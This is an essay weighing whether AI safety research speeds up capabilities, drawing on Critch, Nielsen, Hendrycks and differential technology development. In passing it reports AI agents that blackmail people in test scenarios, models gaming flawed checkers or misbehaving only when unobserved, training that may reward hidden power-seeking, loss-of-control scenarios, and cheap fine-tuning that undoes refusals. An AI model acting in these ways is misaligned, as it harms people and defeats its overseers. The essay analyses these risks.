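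Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how both change as models grow. The company admitted that this forced a difficult trade-off, since research meant for safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It also kept a version of the division for its own projects, with separate categories for capabilities research, which it generally did not publish, for training methods that make models more helpful and honest (including RLHF), and for finding out whether those methods work.

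A newer document, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, puts less emphasis on joint progress and treats alignment as something that has to catch up with capabilities. It predicts that capabilities will improve rapidly and concludes that the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in four areas, including alignment.

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, have an obvious interest in saying that safety requires such models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* tests this claim on 521 AI safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. The researcher had a language model judge whether each main result needed a frontier model, was stronger because of more capable models, or would have been possible without them. The model reached a verdict on 477.

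| Contributions | Needed a frontier model | Helped by more capable models | Did not need them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 | 2.7% | 32.9% | 64.4% |
| Most-cited quarter | 7.3% | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| From frontier companies | 6.1% | 46.6% | 47.3% |

A 2025 study of AI agents that resort to blackmail is an example of research that more capable models "helped". Testing the newest models made its findings more relevant, but DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, also blackmailed someone in 79 per cent of trials of the main scenario. Reliance on more capable models varies a lot by field. They helped with 62.5 per cent of the work on evaluations, while 86.5 per cent of interpretability research and all of the theory did not need them.

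The labels are rough. The researcher checked ten by hand and agreed with five, although every disagreement was by one level and none involved the "needed" category. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, where research that needs frontier models is most likely to be found.

Research that does not need a frontier model may still depend on capabilities progress, because a model that is ordinary today may have been out of reach a few years ago. Before 2023, 88 per cent of contributions did not need more capable models. In 2023, once good chat models were available, the share fell to 61 per cent, and it has stayed close to that since, although models have improved enormously. Safety researchers seem to have gained a lot from one advance in capabilities and much less from those that followed. If so, most kinds of published research could continue during a pause in frontier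 development, though work on evaluations and on controlling untrusted models might slow down.

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Irving used to think that most of the safety research worth doing fitted better inside AI companies, but in *Reflections on AISI* calls this "a bad take". Some research goes most smoothly there, such as work that requires full access to a frontier model's internals, so people in the companies easily come to believe that this is the research that matters.

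Capabilities also depend on alignment, because companies need some alignment to make their models useful. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* encourages capabilities researchers to take up alignment, and lists among the benefits that alignment work can enable a company to launch products. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that technical safety work in the labs "both improves safety and speeds up" AI progress. Irving thought the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but was uneasy about the tradeoff. One forum commenter guesses that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety and ignored the side effects, overall progress would be less than 1 per cent faster.

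Some people think the two kinds of research are also held up by the same missing abilities. The opening post of *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* says that AI systems are bad at messy conceptual reasoning and unreliable at tasks with no clear right answer, and that fixing either would probably speed up AI research in general. A commenter replies that the skills are more separate. Computers can often check answers in mathematics and AI research, so developers can generate huge numbers of attempts and reward the rare one with a clever new idea. Philosophy offers no such signal, so someone who wanted more creative AI researchers would not start by training them on philosophy. The commenter recalls older Claude models reasoning "because 0>1" about decision theory, and doesn't remember such blunders when they did mathematics in other contexts. This anecdote is some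 evidence that an ability can fail to carry over from one subject to another. The commenter does agree that ordinary capabilities work makes models more helpful to alignment researchers.

### What follows for researchers

Because alignment and capabilities research overlap, Ngo argues that alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to show that their work did not also advance capabilities, just as renewable-energy researchers would not if they had to show that their research emitted no carbon.

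This is a good argument against the strictest position, which rejects any research that adds to capabilities, but it doesn't give much reason to drop the distinction. Building wind turbines emits carbon, but people can still tell a wind farm from a coal plant because they can compare the emissions with the emissions avoided. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to measure how much their work adds to capabilities, and finding that it adds something doesn't settle whether the effect is large.

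### Rare and severe failures

Almost all the gains described so far are in ordinary performance, such as more correct proofs or better answers on average. People who worry about catastrophe care more about rare, severe failures, especially ones that happen only when a model could get away with them. Ngo compares this with computer security. In an ideal world, most software engineering would count as security work, because engineers would build security in from the start. In practice, making a system highly secure takes different skills from ordinary engineering, and it typically doesn't happen unless it is some team's main priority. Ngo expects similar pressure on AI developers to accept worse behaviour in rare cases in return for better average performance.

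Research on automatic checkers gives this comparison some support. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that ordinary training works even when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a checker catches 99 of them. Only one of the 901 answers that pass is wrong, so the training data is very clean. But if a model learns what kind of wrong answer the checker misses, it can produce that kind every time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the outcome of training depends more on whether a model can exploit a checker's errors than on how often they occur. The percentage of errors a checker catches can therefore be a good measure of its value for training but not of its value against a model that is working around it.

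Some overlap remains here. DeepSeek's team had to close a loophole in its own grading to get better proofs. The commenter who doubts that alignment and AI research share bottlenecks counts making graders harder to cheat as ordinary capabilities work. Developers have a commercial reason to fix any exploit that lowers the performance they measure. They have much less reason to look for one that doesn't affect measured performance, as would be the case if a model behaved badly only when it was unlikely to be caught.

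Using several methods doesn't guarantee safety either. Three checks that each catch 90 per cent of dangerous actions will together miss one in 1,000 if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if they all miss the same actions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, a 2026 interview, current safety techniques probably won't provide "many 9s of reliability", and there is some reason to expect them all to fail at once. Tom Reed, summarising Irving's views, says the companies' mixture of methods could work, but all the evidence for it comes from models that are below human level in important respects.

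## The case that neither bar measures how safe people are

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks people could be in grave danger even if they sorted every research project correctly and the alignment bar filled first. His reason is that no technical advance makes people safer regardless of who uses it. Michael Nielsen, a former quantum computing researcher who wrote a book about neural networks, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. He thinks very capable AI is dangerous because of the power it gives whoever controls it, even if it does exactly what they ask.

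### No advance is safe in itself

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) addresses technical people who want a research area that is certain to help, so they don't have to worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He says no such area exists, not even alignment.

Critch gives three examples in which alignment researchers succeed in giving an AI system a property they wanted: obedience, interpretability or truthfulness. An obedient AI will help a user who wants to build an unsafe AGI, for instance by writing the code. Critch says people used to think of this as science fiction, and it is now standard practice. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building, so they can build it faster, which may intensify a race between companies. A truthful AI gives accurate answers to everyone, including someone who needs them to build something dangerous.

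Critch thinks people go wrong by merging two contrasts, one between safety research and capabilities research, the other between making humanity safer and making AGI arrive sooner. If these matched, safety research would protect people without hastening AGI, and anything that hastened AGI would put people at risk. Critch denies every part of this:

- Safety research almost always hastens AGI, because companies quickly use any better way of making AI do what they want, both in products and in tools for their own developers.
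- Safety research sometimes makes people less safe, as in the examples above.
- Hastening AGI sometimes makes people safer, for instance by preventing an overhang of computing power.

The overhang example has become less convincing, since early progress seems to have attracted more investment in chips. Critch also suggests that the quick release of GPT-4 helped the public begin to deal with AI, though he says he might be wrong and doesn't rest the argument on it. The boldest of the three claims is that safety research almost always hastens AGI. This is plausible for methods that make a model more useful, but much less so for theory that never contributes to a product. Critch does not estimate the size of the effect.

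One reader objected that an obedient AI that destroyed the world on someone's orders would still have been successfully aligned. Someone who thinks the main danger is AI that does what nobody wanted can therefore expect research on obedience to help on average, without studying how each result will be applied. Another reader compared Critch's essay to announcing that ball bearings are not perfect spheres, arguing that every generalisation has exceptions and that what matters is whether "alignment research makes people safer" is a good approximation. Both replies are reasonable, but to judge how good the approximation is, a researcher still needs some view of who will have powerful AI and what they will do with it.

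### Predicting what people will do with an idea

Critch calls that view a social model. He advises researchers to work out who will receive an idea and how they will use it, but gives no rule for choosing safe research areas. For example, someone with a new interpretability tool might ask whether a company would use it to hold back a deceptive model or only to fix the faults that are delaying a launch. Critch also warns that people who build large alliances benefit from blurring words such as "safety", "alignment" and "security", because each recruit can then assume that the alliance shares their concern.

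Readers tested the method on a hard case: technical work that makes people take safety seriously. One wanted to exempt such work, including BadLlama (an alarming public demonstration involving Meta's Llama models) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Another replied that this work helps because the results are public. If only a shady company had the same findings, it could use them to get around a model's safeguards.

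The most serious objection to the remedy is that nobody has good social models of any technology, even in retrospect. MIRI's researchers could not tell whether their own ideas would advance capabilities, and it is presumably harder to predict what a government or a rival company will do with them. Critch based his choice of career on such a prediction. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he expects people to die out because industries gradually stop needing or serving them, and because a growing and powerful group of people will be content with that. He distinguishes this from losing control of AI, and gives a 44 per cent probability that it will happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after. He therefore works on health technology, hoping that industries which exist to care for people will have a commercial interest in keeping them alive.

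The social model leads Critch to health technology, which few people would count as alignment research and which the two-bar picture would never have suggested. Anyone who doubts that powerful people would accept human extinction, though, has little reason to agree with him. People who use his method will still disagree about which research to do, but they will be arguing about how others will behave, and they can at least bring evidence to that question. Even a rough forecast is better than assuming that it makes no difference who receives the research.

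### Power, whoever holds it

Nielsen objected to the division before Critch did. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he called it a false dichotomy and said that most concrete alignment work is capabilities work. He compared such work to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs went off at random, nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat. He was torn then about whether people should do alignment work, and two years later he had mostly decided against it.

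Nielsen (2025) makes the fuller argument in *ASI existential risk*. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. It would greatly speed up science, and Nielsen thinks that deep scientific understanding always has both good and terrible uses. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. His greatest fear is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. Nobody knows of one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some technology of this destructive kind is waiting to be found, although it need not be cheap. If ASI finds such a recipe, its obedience offers little protection, since somebody may ask for the recipe.

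Developers can train an AI to refuse such requests. Nielsen replies that other people can easily undo this training, and cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent only a few hundred dollars on extra training to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Armed forces and some open-source groups may not want the restrictions at all. Nielsen adds that what an AI should refuse to reveal depends on a changing consensus, while the goal of understanding the world as well as possible stays fixed. An alignment method that works perfectly for one company therefore protects people only if everyone else who builds ASI uses it too.

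Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares this with fire. He says people dealt with fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, not by making matches safe. In 2014, the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and lost another $55 billion to fires. Nielsen calls this kind of work external alignment, and thinks it is slower and more expensive than work on the AI system itself.

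The comparison slightly understates the value of making matches safer. Manufacturers designed matches that light only against the strip on the box, and this was worth doing even though towns still needed fire brigades. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* takes a similar middle position on AI, in response to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that safety is never a property of a model. It argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Nielsen could accept this, since he too wants AI systems that don't go rogue, but he objects to how much of the safety effort goes into the models themselves.

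### Safety that companies already pay for

Nielsen attributes the imbalance to the market. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which soon learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Companies learned that customers, journalists and governments punish such behavior, so they paid for techniques such as RLHF that prevent it. Nielsen calls the result "market-supplied safety". It brings benefits, but it also makes AI easier to sell, which attracts money and speeds up the arrival of ASI.

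Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when a failure quickly harms customers and they can see what caused it, as with airlines, where deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Markets do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with carbon emissions. He expects much of the harm from ASI to be of these kinds. Dangerous abilities may go unnoticed in a model for years. A company that takes credit for designing a drug is unlikely to accept blame when a stranger uses someone else's model, built on the same know-how, to design something deadly.

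Even aviation is less reassuring than it looks. The deputy head of safety at a major airline told Nielsen that the one change he would make was to turn the seats backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but that airlines won't do it because passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of strong demand for safety, presumably because so little else remained to fix, but it also shows that a market can fail to supply safety that customers dislike. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) adds that aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre by a factor of about 100. AI is changing much faster than the institutions that must adapt to it, so the same process may not have time to work.

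Partial alignment may even be more dangerous than none. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has a reason to deploy a badly aligned system because it isn't useful. As its alignment improves, it starts doing valuable work, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge while it is still untrustworthy. If Krueger is right, filling the alignment bar makes people less safe over part of its range.

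In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that helping companies solve the safety problems they can see may do as much harm as capabilities research. Companies have their own reasons to solve these problems, and their leaders are unlikely to allow a release until the problems seem solved, so solving them brings the release forward. Wei Dai recommends making obscure problems obvious instead. A commenter doubted that leaders hold anything back, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" scandal involving its chatbot, Grok. If leaders release systems with obvious faults anyway, fixing those faults does less to hasten release and more to protect people, who would otherwise be living with the faulty systems.

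### Nielsen's test question

Nielsen suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. He thinks the second is nearly always the better choice for an additional person, because companies will always find people willing to do the work they pay for. He recommends work on governance, on a pause or slowdown, and on new institutions to manage technology.

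Some work passes in one respect and fails in another. Nielsen admits that people who work on governance and defence will have to use more and more AI, which strengthens the companies that sell it. Open-source AI is harder to judge. It takes power away from the companies, but it also gives everyone powerful AI, which by his own argument is the danger. In 2023 he wrote that wider access would make the long-term problem worse, but in 2025 he listed open source, "with low confidence", among the strategies that spread power. The question is useful only if people also ask what the new capacity is for.

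His two complaints about alignment research are also in tension. If a company can always hire someone else, one more alignment researcher adds little safety but also does little to speed up AI. Yet Nielsen says that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. That can only be true of someone who did something that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The few people who invented the main techniques might have done so, but a recent recruit is much less likely to have. Still, a person whom a company could easily replace may do more good in a job that nobody else would take.

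### Loss of control

The most common reply to Nielsen is that an AI escaping human control would itself be a catastrophe, and that alignment is how people prevent it. One reader of *ASI existential risk* argued that such an AI would need no recipe for ruin. It could run robots much like today's and a growing share of infrastructure until it could cut people off from basic necessities.

Nielsen does not deny the danger. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and his main objection was that even a controlled and compliant ASI would be extremely destabilising at best. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who works on nothing else will build muscle and still swim slowly.

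Invented figures can illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that people lose control of ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that they destroy themselves with it if they keep control. Their chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent. Perfect alignment would raise it to 80 per cent. If the same research made ASI arrive sooner and so raised the risk of misuse from 20 to 30 per cent, the chance of survival would still be 70 per cent. The risk of misuse would have to exceed 44 per cent for the research to do more harm than good.

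Now suppose the chance of losing control is 5 per cent and the chance of misuse is 50 per cent. The chance of survival is then 47.5 per cent. Perfect alignment raises it to 50 per cent, and a 2.5-point increase in the risk of misuse would cancel that gain. The reply is therefore strong only for people who think loss of control is likely. Under either set of figures, a large risk remains even when the alignment bar is full.

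The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes described a scenario in which much less risk would remain. If a single ASI ends up dominating the world, what happens to everyone depends on its goals, so alignment really is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and one that companies pay for anyway. He thinks the focus on alignment has so far brought a single dominant ASI closer in time but made it less likely to happen at all, and he calls the question "genuinely very complicated". His answer doesn't fully address Byrnes's point, because safety in that scenario depends on whether the alignment work is good enough, and even a lot of funding doesn't guarantee that.

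### Aligned AI as a defence

Other critics hope aligned AI would protect people from misuse. One suggested aligning ASI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have often foreseen dangers early (physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission), so ASI should be able to foresee them too. Another argued that Nielsen's preferred defences only delay the danger, whereas an aligned ASI could provide lasting security.

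This works only if the ASI that follows the principle stays ahead of any ASI that doesn't. Nielsen thinks that unless one organisation achieves totalitarian dominance, others will build ASI with different restrictions or none. Another commenter argued that an ASI able to outdo human institutions would have to dissolve them, and that governments would resist. They thought an ASI loyal to one state or company was more likely.

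Defenders may also face a harder task than attackers. Nielsen points out that starting a fire is much easier than protecting a city from one, and *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* lists a likely advantage for attackers among its neglected problems. One of Nielsen's readers thinks that hardly any technologies outside biotechnology could become recipes for ruin. If so, defenders could concentrate on one field, which would help a great deal, but Nielsen replies that a failure in a single field is enough to cause ruin.

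Nobody knows whether attack or defence would win if both sides had ASI. But people who hope to use AI for defence already assume much of Critch's argument, because their plan depends on the right people having the aligned AI, having it early enough, and choosing to use it to protect everyone else.

### Failures that customers don't notice

The best reply to Nielsen is that the market may pay to align today's products without paying for the alignment that ASI would need. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* also draws this distinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, explained the difference in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought most models of the time were fairly well aligned, but people could still check what those models did by reading the record, and the misbehaviour researchers had found was easy to recognise.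 The hard problem is overseeing systems whose work people can't check. Hubinger worried most about training AI to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, which may reward seeking power and hiding bad motives. In late 2025 developers had done little of this, but he thought they were clearly moving towards it.

By Nielsen's own criteria, we should expect the market to provide too little protection against these failures, because customers can't see them and most of the harm may come years later, to people who never bought the product. His argument is therefore a reason not to join the people already making chatbots polite, but only a weak reason to avoid research on hidden or delayed failures. He partly allows for this by saying that the market "mostly" supplies alignment.

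The two kinds of alignment work are hard to separate completely. Casper argues against separating them in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, and Wei Dai reads Christiano as saying that researchers may have to align present models to learn how to align later ones. If so, some work on products is a step towards solving the harder problem, but it also has the side effects that Nielsen dislikes.

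Researchers also disagree about whether the harder problem will need much more than companies already do. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he left an AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. If he's right, so is Nielsen's claim that more alignment researchers would add little. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in the same article that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet. Leike and Hubinger work for an AI company, so the market pays for some research on the hard problem. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, doubts that it will pay for enough. He thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. He thinks they won't do this without regulation.

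## Asking what a line of work differentially advances

People who accept some of these criticisms still have to decide which research to do and fund. Many of them ask whether a project speeds up protection more than it speeds up the danger. A project that makes AI somewhat more capable can still pass this test, and one that everyone calls alignment research can fail it. The idea is older than the dispute over alignment research and grew out of doubts about whether governments could ban dangerous technologies.

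### From nanotechnology to AI

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the term "differential technological development". Bostrom thought that people probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is perfect. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but with nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. People can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

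Bostrom also recommended developing superintelligence early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it would help them build defences against nanobots sooner. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective. Superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Nielsen also wonders whether people classify technologies by the danger they hear most about, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. Still, he has gradually come to find it plausible that people will need superintelligence to defend themselves. The principle of differential technological development doesn't by itself imply that AI should be slowed down.

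*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) expands Bostrom's few paragraphs into a proposal for governments and funders. It recommends giving preference to safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant. A defensive technology protects people without changing the source of the risk, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does. By these definitions, an alignment method is a safety technology, better computer security is a defensive one, and a narrow AI system that does one job well might be a substitute for a general one. The scheme can include the protective work outside AI models that Nielsen wants and that the two-bar picture leaves out.

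The idea is useful only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, keeps this conclusion under a new name. Solar power is their best evidence on timing. Sandberg, a member of the team, recounts in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, that solar panels could not compete on price at first. Funders persisted, and the price fell by 20 per cent with every doubling of the total shipped.

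Sandberg also reviews attempts to ban technologies. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single body decides on the ban and enforces it. Frontier AI meets the first condition but not the other two. Nielsen still thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. He says the locks on his house won't stop a determined burglar, but he is better off with them.

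### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized a version of the idea among technologists under the name "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin said that the "d" stands for defensive, "or perhaps decentralized, or differential". *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), a review of the idea's first year, adds "democratic". The extra words extend the idea to who controls a technology as well as what it does. A defence that only one government or company could operate would satisfy Bostrom's definition but not Buterin's.

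Investors took up the idea quickly. 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 that Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, had launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who had helped lead the first AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. In *The d/acc Vision*, Buterin (2024) introduced a one-day summit held that November, which covered fields including biological defence, public epistemics (how well people collectively work out what is true), neurotechnology and decentralised AI. The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for investment in safety research to keep pace with capabilities. This is a similar but weaker demand, because equal growth in spending may not bring equal growth in results.

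The summit's list includes fields whose effects people dispute. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people say that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, because they could help people keep up with superintelligent AI. Others tell him they are obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to control individuals. Similarly, a missile shield protects the country that has it, but many analysts of Reagan's "Star Wars" programme argued that a shielded United States would be more likely to strike first. Nielsen worries about such cases because funders increasingly pay for work under this label. He wants several independent evaluators to judge each line of work and reassess it as circumstances change.

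### A test for single papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply the idea to individual papers. They point out that a model's score on a safety test can improve just because the model has become more capable in general. For example, image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, also tend to be better at anomaly detection (noticing inputs unlike those they were trained on). A researcher could therefore build a more accurate classifier and report a gain in safety, even though ordinary progress would have made the classifier just as safe.

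They ask authors to measure two things:

- how much the method improves its safety goal, such as anomaly detection;
- how much the method can raise general capabilities, judged by something that tends to rise with them, such as accuracy on ImageNet or scores in Atari games.

Authors can then argue that they have improved the balance between safety and capabilities. More cautious authors should aim for almost no gain in general capabilities as a side effect. This is possible in anomaly detection, where some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate. Sometimes authors can achieve this by narrowing the goal. Making a model more truthful, for example, may involve making it more accurate, better calibrated (so that its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest. Greater accuracy clearly adds to capabilities, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety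 researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

They also offer a questionnaire that asks authors to name a way in which their work hastens general capabilities or catastrophe. Other questions ask whether the work helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions, whether it improves a skill that general cognitive ability predicts in people, and whether the gain in safety comes from a gain in capabilities. No single answer is decisive, but DeepSeek's proof verifier would raise concern on all of these questions.

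Hendrycks and Mazeika think greater intelligence can make a system safer or more dangerous, and they warn against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing. They want safety researchers to work alongside capabilities researchers, as security engineers do with other software engineers. But because greater capabilities have mixed effects on safety, they want safety researchers to avoid advancing them, so that safety research reliably makes AI safer than it would have become anyway. Some researchers object that certain safety problems can only be studied in more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many other people are advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can use what those people build.

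Someone who judged methods only by their capabilities externalities could end up favouring ones that no company will adopt. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, makes image classifiers harder to fool but also less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. It therefore passes the capabilities test easily, but Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that most image classifiers in real use are trained without it. Their questionnaire covers this problem under a separate heading, competitive pressure.

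### When more safety than capabilities is not enough

Suppose a project passes and demonstrably adds twice as much to alignment as to capabilities. Whether it helps still depends on how fast each kind of research is already moving. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose capabilities research has 40 units of work left before AI becomes dangerous, alignment research has 60 units left, and each completes 10 units a year. AI then becomes dangerous in four years, and alignment research finishes two years too late. A new project contributes 6 units of work to alignment and 3 to capabilities. The table shows the project's effect under three assumptions about alignment research. In all three, alignment research would take six years without the project.

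| Alignment research before the project | Capabilities finishes | Alignment finishes | Alignment is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units left, 10 a year | 3.7 years | 5.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 120 units left, 20 a year | 3.7 years | 5.7 years | 2.0 years |
| Six years of purely serial work | 3.7 years | 6.0 years | 2.3 years |

The same project helps in the first case, makes no difference in the second and does harm in the third. The third case is Soares's, where extra work can't shorten steps that have to be done one after another.

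The general rule follows from how each finishing date moves. Let alignment have *A* units left at *a* a year, and capabilities *C* units left at *c* a year. The delay is then *A/a* − *C/c*. A project that adds *x* units to alignment and *y* to capabilities changes it to

(*A* − *x*)/*a* − (*C* − *y*)/*c* = (*A/a* − *C/c*) − *x/a* + *y/c*.

The delay shrinks only if the project saves more time for alignment (*x/a*) than for capabilities (*y/c*), where the time saved is the gain divided by its yearly rate. In the first case, the project saves 0.6 years for alignment and 0.3 for capabilities. In the second, it saves 0.3 years for each. For purely serial work, it saves no time for alignment, however large *x* is.

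The rule assumes that the project doesn't change the yearly rates. If its results attracted enough investment to raise capabilities progress from 10 units a year to 11, capabilities would finish in about 3.4 years. Even in the first case, alignment would be slightly more than two years late, and the project would do slight harm. A project's effect on investment can therefore matter more than its direct technical contribution.

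No project in the table gets alignment finished first, so if the numbers were exact, cutting the delay from 2.0 years to 1.7 would save nobody. The cut has value because the real numbers are unknown, and the true delay might be small enough for 0.3 years to make the difference. Nobody has real units to put into the formula either, and researchers disagree about whether benchmarks can supply them. But people can often roughly guess who would get something sooner because of a project, and how much sooner.

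### Questions to ask about a project

Four questions help with that guess:

- Who would adopt the result, and what would they do with it?
- How soon would others find it anyway?
- What does publication add?
- Which risk does the work lower, and is anyone else already paying to lower it?

The last question draws on a proposal by TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, who thinks arguments over whether a company's work is "real alignment" are often misdirected. TW123 would instead ask whether the research might reduce existential risk, after allowing for any harm from changing when AGI arrives, and whether markets, governments and the pursuit of status give people too little incentive to do it. Research can meet the second condition even if many people do it, as long as they do it for the public good and not for a reward.

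Venhoff and colleagues steered base models into reasoning like thinking models. Their experiment is a good interpretability project to try the questions on, because people could reasonably classify it as either capabilities or alignment research.

The first question is who would adopt the result. Companies would have little use for the steered model itself, but they might use the finding that base models can already do much of the reasoning and that thinking models mainly learn when to do it. That finding might lead to a cheaper way of training thinking models. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, a forum post about interpretability, distinguishes small improvements to existing methods from discoveries that open up a new approach. Its writer guesses that most interpretability research does little for the first kind, because capabilities researchers can already test small changes faster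 than current interpretability tools could guide them. Another forum member countered that tools for visualising training often do speed up this work. The post's writer is less sure about discoveries, and imagines capabilities researchers ignoring interpretability for years, then rushing into the field once one result improves a model.

Others would probably have found something similar soon, because several groups were already using steering to improve reasoning. If another team would have published the result six months later, publishing it now brings any capabilities or safety gain forward by roughly six months at most. But the delay can differ between companies and safety researchers. Companies look hard for ways to make models reason better, so they might find a method in three months that safety researchers would not have found for two years. In that case, publication helps safety researchers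 more than companies.

Publishing research spreads both the method and the finding. Two people who replied to *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* think interpretability researchers should keep results private unless they have weighed the benefits of publishing against the harms. The writer finds this a reasonable ideal but isn't confident that following it would do more good than harm at present. Withholding a result does the least harm when the idea will certainly come out anyway, because the researcher can discuss it freely once somebody else publishes it. It does more harm when other safety researchers need the result and nobody else is likely to produce it.

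The fourth question is the hardest to answer for this project because the team did not test for any effect on safety. Knowing which internal activity occurs when a model checks a result or changes approach might eventually help people notice when its written reasoning leaves something out, but this is speculation. Publishing the experiment probably advanced both capabilities and safety a little, which is a poor reason either to fund it as safety research or to condemn it. The case for funding would be much stronger if the team used the same method to look for reasoning that a model conceals, because few customers would notice that fault or pay to fix it.

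### Effects that nobody foresaw

All four answers are forecasts, and forecasts about technology are often wrong. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors said the work had no significant military value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. Researchers may not be much better at predicting what an interpretability paper will advance.

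*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay in which John von Neumann wrote that helpful and harmful techniques lie very close together everywhere, and that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He expected safety to come from a long series of small, correct decisions, because most first guesses about a technology's effects are wrong.

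Von Neumann's "never" is too strong. Nielsen says it is often reasonably clear what a current technology does to risk, and gives flame-retardant building materials as an example of one that lowers it. Sandberg thinks people can foresee effects more easily in three situations:

- the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, as when physicists could tell in advance that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than chemical explosives;
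- the technology improves in small steps, so people can learn from earlier versions;
- it spreads slowly enough for people to see what happens.

He considers the approach weakest for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. AI is one of these, yet he calls the application to AI "very clear", because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone has a way to make it safe. The two statements are consistent if the second is only about the order in which whole fields should advance. A funder can be confident that safety methods should come first and still not know which field a particular result will help.

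This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer projects whose benefit is direct and whose side effects would depend on many other people's decisions. It is not a reason to avoid judging effects, because someone who declines to judge them still has to choose a project, and will choose it on other grounds, such as its prospects for publication. Sandberg adds that one sensible funder can get a protective technology started even when the others misjudge it. Likewise, a single mistaken developer can build a dangerous technology, which makes such technologies hard to stop.

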